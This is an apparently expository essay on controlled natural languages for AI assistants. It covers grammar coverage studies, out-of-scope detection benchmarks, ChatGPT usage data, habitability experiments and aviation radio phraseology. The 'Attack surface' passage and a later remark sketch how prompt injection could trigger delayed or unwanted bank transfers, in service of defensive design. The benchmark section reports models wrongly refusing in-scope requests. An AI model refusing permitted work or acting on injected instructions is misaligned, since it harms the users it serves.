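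Adding entries to a lexicon can change the meaning of old sentences. In an example from Attempto, "John regards a woman as a friend", the phrase "as a friend" modifies the verb if the lexicon has "regard" only as a verb with one object. If "regard something as something" is added, the parser prefers that reading and gives the same sentence a different logical form. Fixed commands keep their meanings when new ones are added, but customers' requests become harder to match to them. "Stop the gym payment" has no good match among the bank's four commands. After the bank adds "Cancel *direct debit*" and "Block *shop*", it has two, and a language model can choose the wrong one.

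A new command requires changes to the grammar, the validator, the software that carries it out and the sentence that restates it for the customer. If a model translates customers' requests into the controlled language, the bank also has to retest the model on old requests. Gordon and Matskevich prefer explicit lexicon entries to a learned translation partly because new terms often lack training data, but someone has to write and maintain those entries.

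**Attack surface.** Adding "pay" as a synonym for "transfer" gives an attacker no new actions, because both words lead to the same 7,500 transfers, but adding commands or clauses does give an attacker new actions. Suppose the bank lets customers add "if the balance of *account* is above *amount*" to a transfer, with three accounts and 500 amounts. That creates 11,250,000 new requests (3 × 500 × 7,500), and choosing a request now takes 23.4 bits instead of 12.9. Every transfer still goes to a saved payee and stays within the limit of 500 pounds. But a conditional transfer can wait, so an injected one might run weeks later, after the customer has forgotten the conversation that produced it.

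More general extensions carry more risk. Fuchs also extended RACE so that ACE texts can call procedures in Prolog, a full programming language, which allows recursive calculations that ACE could not previously express. This clearly helps researchers who write their own texts. But if a bank accepted such texts from a model that reads strangers' messages, the bank's security would depend on which procedures the texts could call, and the restricted English around the calls would offer no protection.

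## How many real requests fall outside a closed language?

The bank can leave "Why did that shop charge me twice?" out of its restricted language if hardly anyone asks it. The most careful counts of what a restricted language leaves out come from engineering, where researchers have tried to rewrite every sentence of existing documents in that language.

### Requirements rewritten in restricted English

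Post, Menzel and Podelski (2011), in *Applying Restricted English Grammar on Automotive Requirements*, started with 289 requirements (statements of what a system must do) from five projects at Bosch, the car parts maker. They used a grammar by Konrad and Cheng with 16 sentence patterns that a program can turn into logic, so that a computer could check the requirements for contradictions. One Bosch requirement is that infrared lamps turn off within six seconds of a test request. In the grammar it would read roughly "Globally, it is always the case that if IRTest holds, then LampsOff holds after at most 6 time units".

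Post and colleagues removed 44 items, such as headings, duplicates and statements that didn't specify behaviour. A requirements engineer then sorted the remaining 245 and found 39 (16%) that the grammar could not express. Of these, 25 required that something be possible, but the grammar's patterns cover only what does happen. One rule, for example, stated that when the gear is in P, "it must be possible to start the engine". The researchers added three patterns for possibility, which left 14 requirements (6%) inexpressible.

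Eight of the 14 were so vague that neither the engineer nor the researchers understood them, such as a rule that two torques "depend on the operating state". Five described the product's appearance, including a warning icon with two cars and a star. The last concerned other control units in the car. Post and colleagues conclude that the extended grammar can express every clear behavioural requirement in their sample.

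The 6% can't be used to predict the result for a sixth project, because the researchers added the patterns after seeing the failures and then recounted the same sentences. The other 231 also include requirements that only define data, such as the layout of an error record. The engineer didn't fit those to a pattern, because their content goes into the patterns' slots.

Two people independently rewrote 30 of the requirements to test whether the results depended on the rewriter. They mostly agreed, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. One disagreement concerned a rule about which voltage reading to use when the local one is unavailable. One person, from outside the project, translated the rule as written. The other, an engineer, added two conditions from experience, that an error must have occurred and that the car's data line must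 be working. Both versions fit the grammar, so the requirement counts as expressible either way.

In *On Systematically Building a Controlled Natural Language for Functional Requirements* (2020), Veizaga, Alferez and colleagues built a language called Rimay from 2,755 requirements at Clearstream, a financial services company. To test it, two of the researchers rewrote 460 requirements in Rimay, taken from four documents they had not used to build it. They extended the grammar after each document.

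| Document | Requirements | Expressed | Verb missing | Other content missing | Meaning unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 87 | 74.7% | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| Second | 113 | 85.0% | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Third | 192 | 93.8% | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Fourth | 68 | 94.1% | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Overall, Rimay expressed 405 of the 460 requirements, or 88%. The first row is probably the better guide for a designer about to release a new language. Even after the researchers had studied 2,755 requirements to build the grammar, a quarter of the next document didn't fit. Veizaga and colleagues largely blame the verb "use", which appeared five times and was new to them. But even if those five requirements had fit, the first document would have reached only 80%. The researchers didn't run the original grammar on the last two documents, so the later rise may be due to the extensions or to easier documents.

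Rimay also relies heavily on open slots. In one of its sentences, a system must let people "select a 5, 6, 8 or 9-digit account number". The grammar fixes the words that grant the permission but accepts any text for what is permitted. A language with only closed slots, like the bank's, would have expressed far fewer of the 460.

The rewriting took about 200 hours, or 26 minutes per requirement including time spent on the grammar. *Specifying Industrial System Requirements using Specification Patterns* objects that experts in formal methods did the rewriting in all earlier automotive studies, so there was little evidence on how the intended users would manage. Post and colleagues do call their rewriter a requirements engineer, but they had only one. *Reassessing the Pattern Based Approach for Formalizing Requirements in the Automotive Domain* repeated the exercise on heavy road vehicles and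 again found the patterns broadly applicable, though with some difficulties.

Requirements are also easier than user requests to express in the restricted language. Analysts write them for colleagues who will check them, so most requirements already name the system, the action and the conditions, whereas a customer might type only "send Maya the usual".

### Different words for the same thing

Some requests fail only because the user chose a different word than the designer did. In *The vocabulary problem in human-system communication*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) asked people to name things in five areas related to computer applications. In every area, the probability that two people preferred the same word was below 0.2.

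This limits how well any single name can work. Suppose a share p₁ of people use the first word, p₂ the second, and so on. The probability that two randomly chosen people use the same word is

p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

If the most popular word has a share p, the sum includes p² and so is at least p². When the sum is below 0.2, p is therefore below √0.2, or about 45%. A designer who uses the first word that occurs to him will match a given user less than one time in five. If he surveys the users and adopts their most popular word, he will still miss more than half of them.

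Suppose that 30% of the bank's customers say "freeze" when they want to freeze a card, 20% say "block", 15% say "lock", 15% say "stop", 10% say "cancel" and 10% say "suspend". Two customers would then use the same word 19.5% of the time, and a typed command that accepted only "freeze" would reject 70% of customers. Accepting "block" and "lock" as well would reduce this to 35%. Furnas and colleagues, as quoted on Durusau's blog, report that long lists of alternative names raised success rates three- to five-fold. But lists can't resolve every case, because some customers say "cancel my card" when they want to close the account behind it.

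Translated entry removes most of this problem. A language model can turn "block my card" into the freeze command without a list, and it can use the rest of the message to interpret "cancel". It can't translate "Cancel my gym's direct debit", because the bank has no command with that meaning.

Rimay gives a rough idea of how the two problems compare. During the test, Veizaga and colleagues had to change or add 13 verb groups. For six, they only added a verb to an existing group, such as "export" to the group for "send", or "set" to the group for "update". A translating model could often have chosen the existing verb instead. The other seven groups were new, including "split", "search" and "subscribe", and the language had no synonyms for these verbs. The researchers counted verb groups and don't report how many requirements each group affected.

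### Recognising a request that has no command

A model that translates requests into commands should flag any request that no command fits. Researchers call these requests out of scope and measure recall, the share of them that a system identifies.

The standard test, CLINC150, comes from *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019). It covers 150 intents (kinds of request that an assistant supports) in ten areas such as banking and travel. Crowd workers wrote 22,500 supported requests and 1,200 unsupported ones, such as "create a contact labeled mom". BERT, the best classifier of the time, assigned about 96% of the supported requests to the right intent. But no system identified more than 66% of the unsupported requests as unsupported, so at least a third of them would have triggered an unrelated action.

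In August 2026, Rodrigues and Vas reran the test in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*. They compared RoBERTa, a BERT variant they trained on the labelled examples, with Claude Haiku 4.5, which they gave only the list of intents.

| | RoBERTa | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right intent, supported requests | 96.0% | 89.2% |
| Recall, unsupported requests | 58.1% | 85.6% |

Claude missed 144 of the 1,000 unsupported test requests, compared with 419 for RoBERTa, but it made more mistakes on the supported ones. From the published scores one can work out that it wrongly refused about 160 of the 4,500 supported requests, and RoBERTa about 10. The remaining errors are wrong commands, and the total depends on how often users ask for something unsupported:

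| Share of requests outside the language | Wrong commands per 10,000, RoBERTa | Wrong commands per 10,000, Claude |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 570 | 760 |
| 10% | 760 | 800 |
| 30% | 1,520 | 940 |

The two are level at about 11%, so a designer must estimate that share even to choose a classifier. With four commands instead of 150 intents, Claude would probably confuse supported requests less often, and its better recall would matter more. Claude also adapts to new commands. When Rodrigues and Vas trained RoBERTa on half of the intents and tested it on the other half, it scored zero because it could not output a label that was not in its training data. Claude scored about 94% on each half.

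Haiku 4.5 is a small model and more than a year old, so current models can probably do better. Checks outside the model also help. *Intent Engine* (2026) describes a system that turns requests about running computer services into targets in a fixed schema, and an ordinary program then validates those targets. With GPT-4.1 mini, the system rejected 192 of 195 invalid requests (98.5%). The 195 included unsupported requests, such as one to deploy a service "with the lowest carbon footprint", which the schema has no field for. They also included ambiguous, malformed and contradictory requests, so the figure does not measure recall on unsupported requests alone.

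When only a prompt defines an assistant's purpose, models vary widely in how well they recognize out-of-scope requests. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) gave models 21 narrow roles and asked them plain exam questions on other subjects. In English, Qwen3 235B refused 99.3% of these questions, Llama 3.3 70B refused 69.7%, and Llama 3.1 8B refused 25.5%. Mistral 24B refused 99.9%, but it also refused 27% of the questions it was supposed to answer. Exam questions are easy to distinguish from requests to a scheduling assistant, so these models might do worse on out-of-scope requests closer to their role.

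People also have trouble telling which requests fall outside a system's scope. When Larson and colleagues asked crowd workers for requests outside the 150 intents, only about 69% of the requests they wrote were actually outside. The researchers chose how many unsupported requests to include in the test set (1,000 of 5,500), so that proportion doesn't measure how often real users make such requests.

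The tests miss requests that are only partly supported. CLINC150 gives each request one label and doesn't record its details. "Send Maya 50 pounds if my salary has arrived" would count as a correctly recognised transfer, although the bank's language can't express the condition. In the Clearstream documents, missing content other than the verb caused 28 of the 55 failures. If the same is true of bank customers' requests, out-of-scope tests will miss many of those that a closed language can't express.

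### What people ask a general assistant for

ChatGPT accepts any request, so its records show what people ask for when they have no list of commands. OpenAI uses a language model to classify a million messages a month from adults with personal accounts. Rijo (2026) analyses the data up to September 2026 in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. Southern (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Data* that about one message in five seeks information.

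A designer can turn a request into a finite command if she can list the actions and the possible values in advance, and ordinary software can then do the work. The last column applies this standard to OpenAI's categories:

| Kind of request | Share | Could it be a finite command? |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as how-to advice, tutoring and health questions | 28.1% | Rarely, because the answer depends on the user's situation |
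| Writing | 21.4% | Only with an open slot for the text |
| Seeking information | about 20% | Often, if a database holds the answer |
| Images and other media | 8.8% | Only with an open slot for the description |
| Help with programming, maths and data analysis | 4.6% | Calculations can, most programs can't |
| Everything else, including chat | about 17% | Rarely |

A closed language could handle at most about 25% of messages, even if every information request were a database query and every technical request a calculation. The 25% is an upper limit because many people looking for information want an explanation or a comparison rather than a single fact. Commands with open slots could also cover requests for writing and images, which would bring the total to about 55%. The remaining 45% consists of requests for advice, conversation and other things that a list of commands would do little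 to help with.

The open slots contribute much less than a reader might infer from the 55%. According to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, most writing requests are for changes to text that the user supplies. "Shorten *text*" names a definite operation, but a language model still has to read the text, which may contain an injection, and decide what to leave out. Users may want the result to sound friendlier or to avoid blaming a colleague, and each wish needs another command or open slot.

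OpenAI's classifier gives every message one of 23 labels, and its *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) sorts work messages into 165 activities, such as developing marketing content. These labels describe what a request is about but don't specify what to do, so they don't show that a short list of possible requests would be enough. For example, requests for marketing content from two shopkeepers who need different advertisements would get the same label.

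A second classification leads to a similar conclusion. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) separates asking (the user wants information), doing (the user wants an output or a completed task) and expressing (the user wants neither). ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* cites an earlier study that put asking at nearly half and doing at 40%. The 40% includes requests such as writing an email, so not all of it is commands.

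Researchers outside OpenAI have found the same preference for questions, at least about health. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analyses 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that American volunteers shared between July 2025 and June 2026. Health was the most common main subject, at about one conversation in ten. Users asked a question in 80% of the health conversations and asked ChatGPT to write or produce something in only 6%.

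Work requests may be no more regular than other requests. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that decisions are the largest category of American work use, at 21.6%, and that requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% in a year. A vocabulary designed for one job would also miss many of its users' requests. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) found that 16.8% of work messages concerned tasks that traditionally belong to another occupation. Among messages specific to some occupation, the share was 43.5%.

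These figures leave out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so they understate business and technical use. The mix of requests also changes quickly. Between July 2024 and September 2026, writing fell from 34.1% to 21.4% of messages and technical help from 13.5% to 4.6%, while images and other media rose from 2.0% to 8.8%. A list of commands based on the 2024 figures would have suited users' requests less well by 2026.

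The 25% ceiling applies to a closed language that replaces a general assistant, not to the bank's. The bank's customers mostly open the app to deal with their money, so a much larger share of their requests could be commands. The bank would need to count its own customers' requests, but the logs of an already restricted assistant will understate the share that falls outside the language. Suppose a customer needs ten things a month, eight that the assistant supports and two that it doesn't. She tries the two unsupported ones in January, fails, and telephones the bank about them for the rest of the year. The year's log will contain 96 supported requests and 2 failures, which puts 2% of her requests outside the language, although 20% of her needs are.

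## Can people learn to stay within a restricted language?

The customer who stopped asking for two unsupported services after January learned one limit of the bank's language from experience. With direct entry she would also have to learn its wording, for example that the command is "Freeze", not "Block". *Habitability* (Watt, 1968) calls a language habitable if its users can express themselves without straying into sentences it doesn't allow. Watt argued that any interesting subject calls for far more English sentences than a program can accept, so the designer has to leave out most of them, choosing ones that users will rarely miss.

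### Why writing is harder than reading

English speakers can read most controlled English without help, but to write it they also have to know which words and constructions it excludes. A customer who reads "Freeze the debit card" understands it at once, but she can't tell from it that "Block the debit card" will fail.

Three years earlier, Watt had illustrated the difficulty in *A Prerequisite to the Utility of Microgrammars* with the example of an American archaeologist who meets a French colleague who knows a little English. The American tries a few simple sentences, sees that they work, and moves on to similar ones until he says something the Frenchman can't follow. He will keep going beyond the English his colleague knows, because every sentence he tries is normal English to him. The Frenchman does this less often, since he notices whenever he has to invent an unfamiliar expression.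 Watt thought programmers were in the Frenchman's position, so people would find it easier to stay within a programming language than within a small part of their own language. He mentioned a similar remark that foreigners learn Basic English easily but English speakers struggle to avoid the forbidden words. He knew of no experiment that had tested either claim.

Watt also predicted that people's mistakes would tend to be close variants of sentences the computer had already accepted. After "Is a neuron here?" works, a user will probably try "Is there a neuron here?" or "Are there any neurons here?", or ask about a cell instead. He advised designers to accept close variants of every sentence they allow, a property he called extrapolative symmetry. The bank could do this by accepting "my debit card" as well as "the debit card". But adding synonyms is not enough when a variant has a new meaning.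 For example, a customer who can list her transactions for May will expect to be able to list them for last week.

### What people did in experiments

The early evidence looks contradictory. Michaelis, Chapanis and colleagues (1977), in *Word usage in interactive dialog with restricted and unrestricted vocabularies*, started from a problem-solving experiment which had found that people can adapt to a limited vocabulary. The words people used had little in common with standard lists of frequent English words, and very few were used by nearly everybody. Michaelis and colleagues concluded that a small vocabulary can work if the designer tailors it to the task. Yet Zoltan-Ford later cited a paper from the same year by Kelly and Chapanis, two members of this team, for the view that restricted English is hard to learn and frustrating to use.

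#### Learning from rejection

Zoltan-Ford (1991), in *How to get people to say and type what computers can understand*, tested whether people would pick up a program's language without being told to. She recruited 48 adults who worked in Baltimore and were inexperienced with computers, and gave each 30 memos from an imaginary company. The memos asked them to add products to an inventory, change entries or look something up. Half typed and half spoke. A hidden experimenter interpreted their messages, but they believed a program was doing it.

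The experimenter carried out any clear request from half of the participants, but accepted only messages worded like the program's own from the other half. One participant in the second group wrote "I need to know how much we are charging" for some waste paper baskets, and got the reply "I don't understand. Do you need to input, alter or retrieve an item?" The participant then wrote "I need to retrieve an item", which was accepted.

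The program also wrote either in full sentences, as here, or tersely, as in "Enter, change or display product?" The table gives the share of tasks on which people's first message matched the program's wording.

| Group | Tasks 1–10 | Tasks 11–20 | Tasks 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted, terse program | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Restricted, full sentences | 65% | 90% | 95% |
| Unrestricted, terse program | 44% | 53% | 58% |
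| Unrestricted, full sentences | 22% | 18% | 18% |

People who could write anything imitated the program only loosely. They matched the length of its sentences, and about 78% of their messages contained the right verb, but they added "please" or left out a word. The restricted group made the same mistakes at first and then corrected them, because otherwise they couldn't continue. They averaged about 10.5 rejected messages each over the session. Full sentences caused nearly three times as many rejections as terse ones. The program accepted "I want to" or "I need to", but many people are used to "I would like to".

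The restricted language in this experiment had only three actions, and once the user had chosen one, the program asked for each remaining detail in turn. The results show that people can learn a few fixed phrases within ten tasks. This is encouraging for a bank with four commands, but it is little evidence of whether people can learn a language as large as ACE.

#### A restricted language over the telephone

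Speech Graffiti, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, is more demanding. It is a spoken language for querying any simple database, with phrases of the form "slot is value". To find out when a film is on, the caller says "Theater is the Manor. Title is Tuck Everlasting. What are the show times?"

In *Speech Graffiti vs. Natural Language*, Tomko and Rosenfeld had 23 people, mostly students, telephone two film information services, one that used Speech Graffiti and one that accepted ordinary English. The participants attempted eight tasks with each service and spent 10 to 15 minutes on a web tutorial before using Speech Graffiti.

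| | Speech Graffiti | Ordinary English |
|---|---|---|
| People who preferred it | 17 | 6 |
| Tasks completed | 67.9% | 67.4% |
| Average turns per completed task | 8.2 | 3.8 |
| Average time per completed task | 68 seconds | 71 seconds |
| Words misrecognised | 35% | 51% |

The last row probably explains much of the first. By the researchers' rough count, the more flexible service, which accepted ordinary English, misunderstood about half of what an average caller said, compared with about a quarter for Speech Graffiti. Tomko and Rosenfeld accepted that very accurate speech recognition might make their language unnecessary, though they didn't expect that accuracy soon.

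Tomko and Rosenfeld's *Speech Graffiti habitability* reports a second analysis, of 3,626 utterances by callers to the Speech Graffiti service. Of these, 82% fitted the service's grammar, but individual callers ranged from 41% to 99%. Callers above 80% completed an average of 6.9 of the eight tasks, compared with 3.5 for those below. Most people improved during the session. The six who preferred ordinary English produced 45% of the requests that did not fit the grammar, and none of them reached 80% even in the second half.

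About a fifth of the errors were ordinary English questions, such as "When is Austin Powers playing at Showcase West?" Another fifth came from oversights in the grammar and weren't really the callers' fault. Some of the rest came from the system's help, which listed words such as "show times" when a caller asked for the options. The caller then repeated one of them, but a valid request needed "what are the" before it. A bank that displays "Freeze *card*" as a hint can therefore expect some customers to type exactly those words.

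#### Banking by voice

In *Designing habitable dialogues for speech-based interaction with computers*, Hone and Baber (2001) tested two systems that resemble the bank's assistant. The first was a voice-controlled cash machine with a language of only 14 words and phrases. All 22 participants had already said each one at least three times to train the speech recogniser, and the screen always showed which ones were valid. Fifteen participants still said something the machine couldn't accept.

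Three people added "pounds" to an amount, and two said "statement" instead of "order statement". Five people used valid phrases too early. Four of them asked for cash while the screen showed a balance, when the only options were "service" (return to the main menu) and "quit". They wanted cash and had no reason to say "service" except that the machine required it. Hone and Baber recommend offering what the user is likely to want next instead of commands for moving between screens.

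In their other experiment, 30 people used a telephone bank to attempt four tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. Half of them heard a short menu ("balance, statement, others"). The other half heard "Which service do you require?" and weren't told which 27 answers the system accepted. People with the menu completed 2.6 of the four tasks on average, and those with the open question completed 1.1. The only wording errors in the menu group came from two people who said "other" instead of "others".

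The open question also left people unsure why a request had failed. The speech recogniser caused 35 failures after which the caller got another chance. The right response was to repeat the same words, and callers did so 17 times. The other 18 times they changed a correct request and risked making it invalid.

Hone and Baber suggest that people follow spoken menus more closely than menus on a screen. That may be true, but the menus were not the only difference between the cash machine and the telephone bank. Only the cash machine made people say commands such as "service" to move between screens.

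### Three ways to help the user

#### Error messages

A useful error message has to tell the customer which kind of limit she has met. Suppose the bank's validator rejects three requests:

| Request | Problem | Helpful reply |
|---|---|---|
| "Block the debit card" | The word | "Use 'Freeze the debit card'." |
| "Transfer 501 pounds from the current account to Maya" | The value | "The most you can transfer is 500 pounds." |
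| "Cancel my gym's direct debit" | There is no such command | "You can't cancel direct debits here." |

If the reply to all three is "I don't understand", she may then try "Stop my gym's direct debit" and "End my gym's direct debit", although no wording will work. To produce the reply in the first row, the program can replace the unknown word with each permitted one, keep the sentences that are valid, and use a list of synonyms to suggest the one closest in meaning. It should ask before running its suggestion, because a word such as "cancel" can mean more than one thing.

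People have to fail before they can learn from error messages. Zoltan-Ford's participants were paid to finish their memos, but a customer who has other ways to reach her bank may not put up with ten rejections.

Clear instructions prevent some failures but not all. Hone and Baber cite a telephone service that asked people "Will you accept this call?" Only 54.5% of the responses were a plain "yes" or "no". When the prompt included an instruction to say one or the other, the share rose to 80.5%.

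#### Predictive editors

A predictive editor prevents invalid requests by showing everything that can legally come next at each point in a sentence. This shifts the effort from improving the machine's understanding to helping users write their requests. In *Issues for Ease of Use in personal computing*, Tennant (1982) argued that researchers had done too little on the user's side. He thought computers were still very far from handling unlimited typed English, and proposed designing a subset of English around its users' needs.

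The customer who wants to send Maya 50 pounds would build the command like this:

| Sentence so far | What the editor offers | Commands still possible |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Show, Transfer, Freeze, List | 7,541 |
| Transfer | An amount from 1 to 500 pounds | 7,500 |
| Transfer 50 pounds | Her three accounts | 15 |
| Transfer 50 pounds from the current account | Her five saved payees | 5 |
| Transfer 50 pounds from the current account to Maya | Nothing but "Send" | 1 |

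The editor fills in "from the" and "to" automatically, because the grammar allows nothing else there. It works out which words can come next just as constrained decoding does, but it shows the list to a person. A customer who wants none of the four verbs can give up or call the bank, whereas a constrained model has to pick one.

She doesn't always find out so early. If she wants to pay Maya only once her own salary has arrived, the editor lets her build the whole transfer before she discovers that she can't add an "if". In a richer language, someone could write most of a long rule before discovering that the language has no "unless".

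Reading the lists also takes time. Tomko and Rosenfeld note that systems that lead users step by step suit beginners but are tedious for experts who know what they want. A customer who has paid Maya fifty times could type the sentence without reading the lists, so a good editor shows them only when the customer pauses.

A large vocabulary is harder to handle. The customer can read a list of five payees at a glance, but with ACE's large lexicon, the editor would have to offer tens of thousands of nouns after the word "every". In practice it would wait for her to type a few letters and then show the nouns that begin with them. She would then have to guess the designer's word, which is the problem the editor was meant to solve. Speech makes this worse because listeners have to remember the options. Hone and Baber cite a recommended maximum of four options per prompt. With that limit, an assistant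 with 150 commands would need four levels of menus before the customer had filled a single slot.

#### Conceptual authoring

In conceptual authoring, the user fills gaps in a structure stored by the program instead of writing sentences. The program generates a sentence from the structure and updates it after each choice. Drafter-II, described at the start, works this way. At the bank, the customer might begin with "Do this action". When she replaces "this action" with a transfer, the program displays "Transfer some amount from some account to some payee". She can then choose the payee first and the amount last, which a predictive editor that works from left to right doesn't allow.

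The advantage grows with longer requests. For a standing order that depends on her salary, she could start from "If this event happens, then do this action" and expand either half. She would see from the beginning whether the language allows conditions. The program also never has to parse her request, since it built the sentence from a structure it already had.

Conceptual authoring asks users to read sentences instead of writing them, which is easier. They can still misread the generated sentences as easily as ACE's paraphrases. The customer also has to navigate the designer's categories. To stop a payment, for example, she must know whether to look under payments, cards or payees, which can be as confusing as writing the request from scratch.

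### Do people prefer freedom or guidance?

Most participants in these studies preferred guidance. Hone and Baber's callers rated the menu easier to use than the open question, and 17 of Tomko and Rosenfeld's 23 callers chose the restricted language. *Do We Need Natural Language?*, which used a puzzle game, similarly suggests that for some well-defined tasks, guiding people towards a consistent artificial language can improve their experience and make the system easier to build.

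But neither telephone study tested a system that could reliably understand free requests. The system that asked the open question "Which service do you require?" accepted only 27 phrases, and the film service for ordinary English misrecognized half the words. People may have disliked the hidden limit in the first and the recognition errors in the second, and they might have strongly preferred a system that understood free requests. The people guided by menus weren't enthusiastic either. On a scale where 4 is neutral and higher numbers mean disagreement, their average response to "I would use this system" was 4.4, compared with 5.1 for the open-question group, a difference that could be due to chance.

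Attitudes also depended on how well each person managed the language. Among the Speech Graffiti callers, satisfaction rose with the share of their requests that followed the grammar, and the four with the lowest shares all preferred ordinary English. An average therefore hides the difference between people who get on well with a restricted language and people who don't. A research project can count 17 out of 23 as a success, but a bank has to serve the other quarter of its customers too. Its customers will also vary more in age and education than students at one university.

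The split seems less severe when the language is very small or the task very regular. Zoltan-Ford's participants had three verbs and constant prompting, and both her restricted and her unrestricted groups liked computers better afterwards than before. When Tomko and Rosenfeld (2004), in *Shaping spoken input in user-initiative systems*, told people to "speak simply" and rejected conversational requests, every user adapted and completed tasks. However, a plain style leaves users much more room than a fixed grammar does.

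In all of these experiments, people used the language for only one session, usually just after practising it, so we don't know how much a customer who opens her banking app once a month would remember.

### Does a translating model remove the problem?

Hone and Baber distinguish five ways a spoken request can fail: the system does not offer the service, it does not accept the request at that point in the conversation, the sentence has the wrong form, a word is unknown, or the recogniser mishears. With translated entry, a language model handles most problems with wording. It can interpret "fifty pounds", "statement" instead of "order statement", and a question about Austin Powers in ordinary English. If the surrounding software allows it, the customer can also ask for cash while looking at her balance.

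The model can't supply a service that doesn't exist, and we can learn little from the experiments about how people deal with that. In nearly every experiment, the researchers gave people tasks the system could do and then counted wording errors, as Hone and Baber acknowledge. An experimenter who assigns the tasks can't learn what people would have asked for on their own. So the studies mostly measured the wording problem, which models have since made much easier.

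The remaining part may get harder. Watt listed three things that would keep users within bounds: they know that they are at a computer, they came to discuss a particular subject, and somebody has warned them that the machine understands only a little English. Callers do respond to such a warning. Tomko and Rosenfeld found that when people slipped into ordinary English with Speech Graffiti, they used only 94 different sentence patterns, compared with about 580 in the service that invited ordinary English. They left out phrases such as "can you give me". An assistant that replies in fluent English gives the impression that it understands much more, so its customers have no reason to keep their requests simple.

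Each success also encourages users to go a step further, as it did with Watt's archaeologist. A customer finds that "send Maya fifty quid" works, and so does "give Maya the fifty I owe her". She then tries "send Maya fifty quid once I've been paid", which she sees as just another way to ask for a transfer. The model may drop the condition and produce a valid but wrong command. A predictive editor would have shown her that she couldn't add a condition.

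People can't easily guess such limits. The crowd workers in the previous section often thought supported requests were unsupported, and a customer who makes that mistake won't ask for something the bank offers.

Replying in the closed language, for example by ending every transfer with "Transfer 50 pounds from the current account to Maya", may help the customer learn it, since people imitate what they read, but probably only a little. When people in Zoltan-Ford's study could word their requests freely, they matched the program's wording only 35% of the time, and those who saw full sentences didn't improve. The customer doesn't need to learn the wording as long as the model interprets hers correctly. She does need to know which four things the assistant can do and that it can't delay any of them until her salary arrives. The bank can display this next to the text box, and the model can repeat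 it whenever it has to leave out part of a request. A list of 150 commands would be too long to read, so most customers would discover the limits only when they asked for something the assistant couldn't do.

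## How do industries with restricted languages handle messages the language lacks?

Aviation has had to decide in advance what people should do when its restricted language lacks the words they need, because a pilot whose landing gear has jammed needs an answer on the same radio within minutes and can't telephone a branch as a bank customer can. Aviation accident reports record what happens when people do something else.

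### Fixed phrases on the radio

Controllers and pilots handle routine matters in standard phraseology, a set of sentence patterns with slots. One pattern in *Appendix 1 to AMC1 SERA.14001 General*, published by Britain's aviation regulator, the UK CAA, is "CONTACT (unit call sign) (frequency) [NOW]". According to the UK CAA's *GM1 SERA.14001 for Appendix 1 General*, the speaker must fill in the items in round brackets and may omit the words in square brackets. Unlike the bank's four commands, the phraseology can express some conditions. For example, "WHEN READY, CONTACT (unit call sign) (frequency)" lets the pilot choose when to make contact.

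The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets the international standards, puts the vocabulary at around 400 words, each with a precise meaning. The words also need to sound distinct. Wynne notes in *The Psychological Reality of ESP Processing* that a controller has to say "climb" because "ascend" could be heard as "descend". In one accident that ICAO describes, a controller said "descend two four zero zero feet". The pilot heard "two" as "to", went down to 400 feet and hit high ground.

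The main safeguard is the read-back, in which the pilot repeats the instruction and the controller listens for mistakes. According to the pilots' federation IFALPA, it confirms that the pilot heard the clearance correctly, that the controller said what he meant to say, and that only the right aircraft will act on it. Like the bank's read-back of a command, it fails if nobody notices the error. In April 2024 a controller told a United Airlines crew to stop short of a runway, and the crew read back that they would cross it. Wynne reports that neither side caught the mistake, and a Southwest plane had to abandon its take-off at 110 knots.

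### What pilots say when there is no phrase

European rules allow pilots and controllers to use plain language "only when standardised phraseology cannot serve an intended transmission", according to the French Ministry of Ecology's *New phraseology* (2017). In one emergency cited by ICAO, a light aircraft couldn't lower its landing gear, and 60% of the dialogue required plain language. Routine flights need it too. ICAO found no standard phrase for "Can we keep high speed?", or for a pilot's question about whether his plane or another was ahead in the queue to land.

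ICAO once hoped that a radio language based on simplified English would meet these needs. It gave up the idea and concluded that no form of speech suits human communication better than natural language, because people can use it to express things nobody foresaw. Meanwhile, investigators had found poor English among the causes of three accidents that killed more than 800 people, and later of a 1996 mid-air collision that killed 349. In one crash, the controller could tell that the crew's position reports didn't make sense, but he didn't know enough English to question them.

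In 2003 ICAO therefore adopted requirements for plain language as well as phraseology. ICAO's *Improving English Radiotelephony Communication Efficiency under Non routine situations* records that, since March 2008, pilots and controllers have had to demonstrate "operational" ability in the language they use on the radio. They still use the restricted phraseology, but the tests cover plain language.

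Plain language brings back the indirectness that the phraseology removes. In 2010 a controller in Chicago saw smoke coming from the brakes of a Polish airliner and told the crew "you might want to pull into the pad". Wynne reports that they didn't respond until he said "just stop".

### Avianca flight 52

On 25 January 1990, an Avianca flight from Colombia ran out of fuel near New York's Kennedy airport and crashed, killing 73 of the 158 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its official investigation as *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991). Because of bad weather, controllers had put the plane in a holding pattern three times, for about 77 minutes in total.

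A pilot in distress should begin with "Mayday", and a pilot with an urgent but lesser problem with "Pan-pan". Controllers told the investigators that they would respond immediately to either, or to "emergency". The first officer, who made all the radio calls, used none of these words. At 8:44 pm he said "I think we need priority". About two minutes later he said the plane could wait only five more minutes and could no longer reach Boston, its alternate airport, because "we run out of fuel now". A second controller, who was on the phone to the approach controllers, missed the remark about Boston and told them only that the plane could wait five more minutes. They gave it routine treatment, including a full circle to space it from other traffic.

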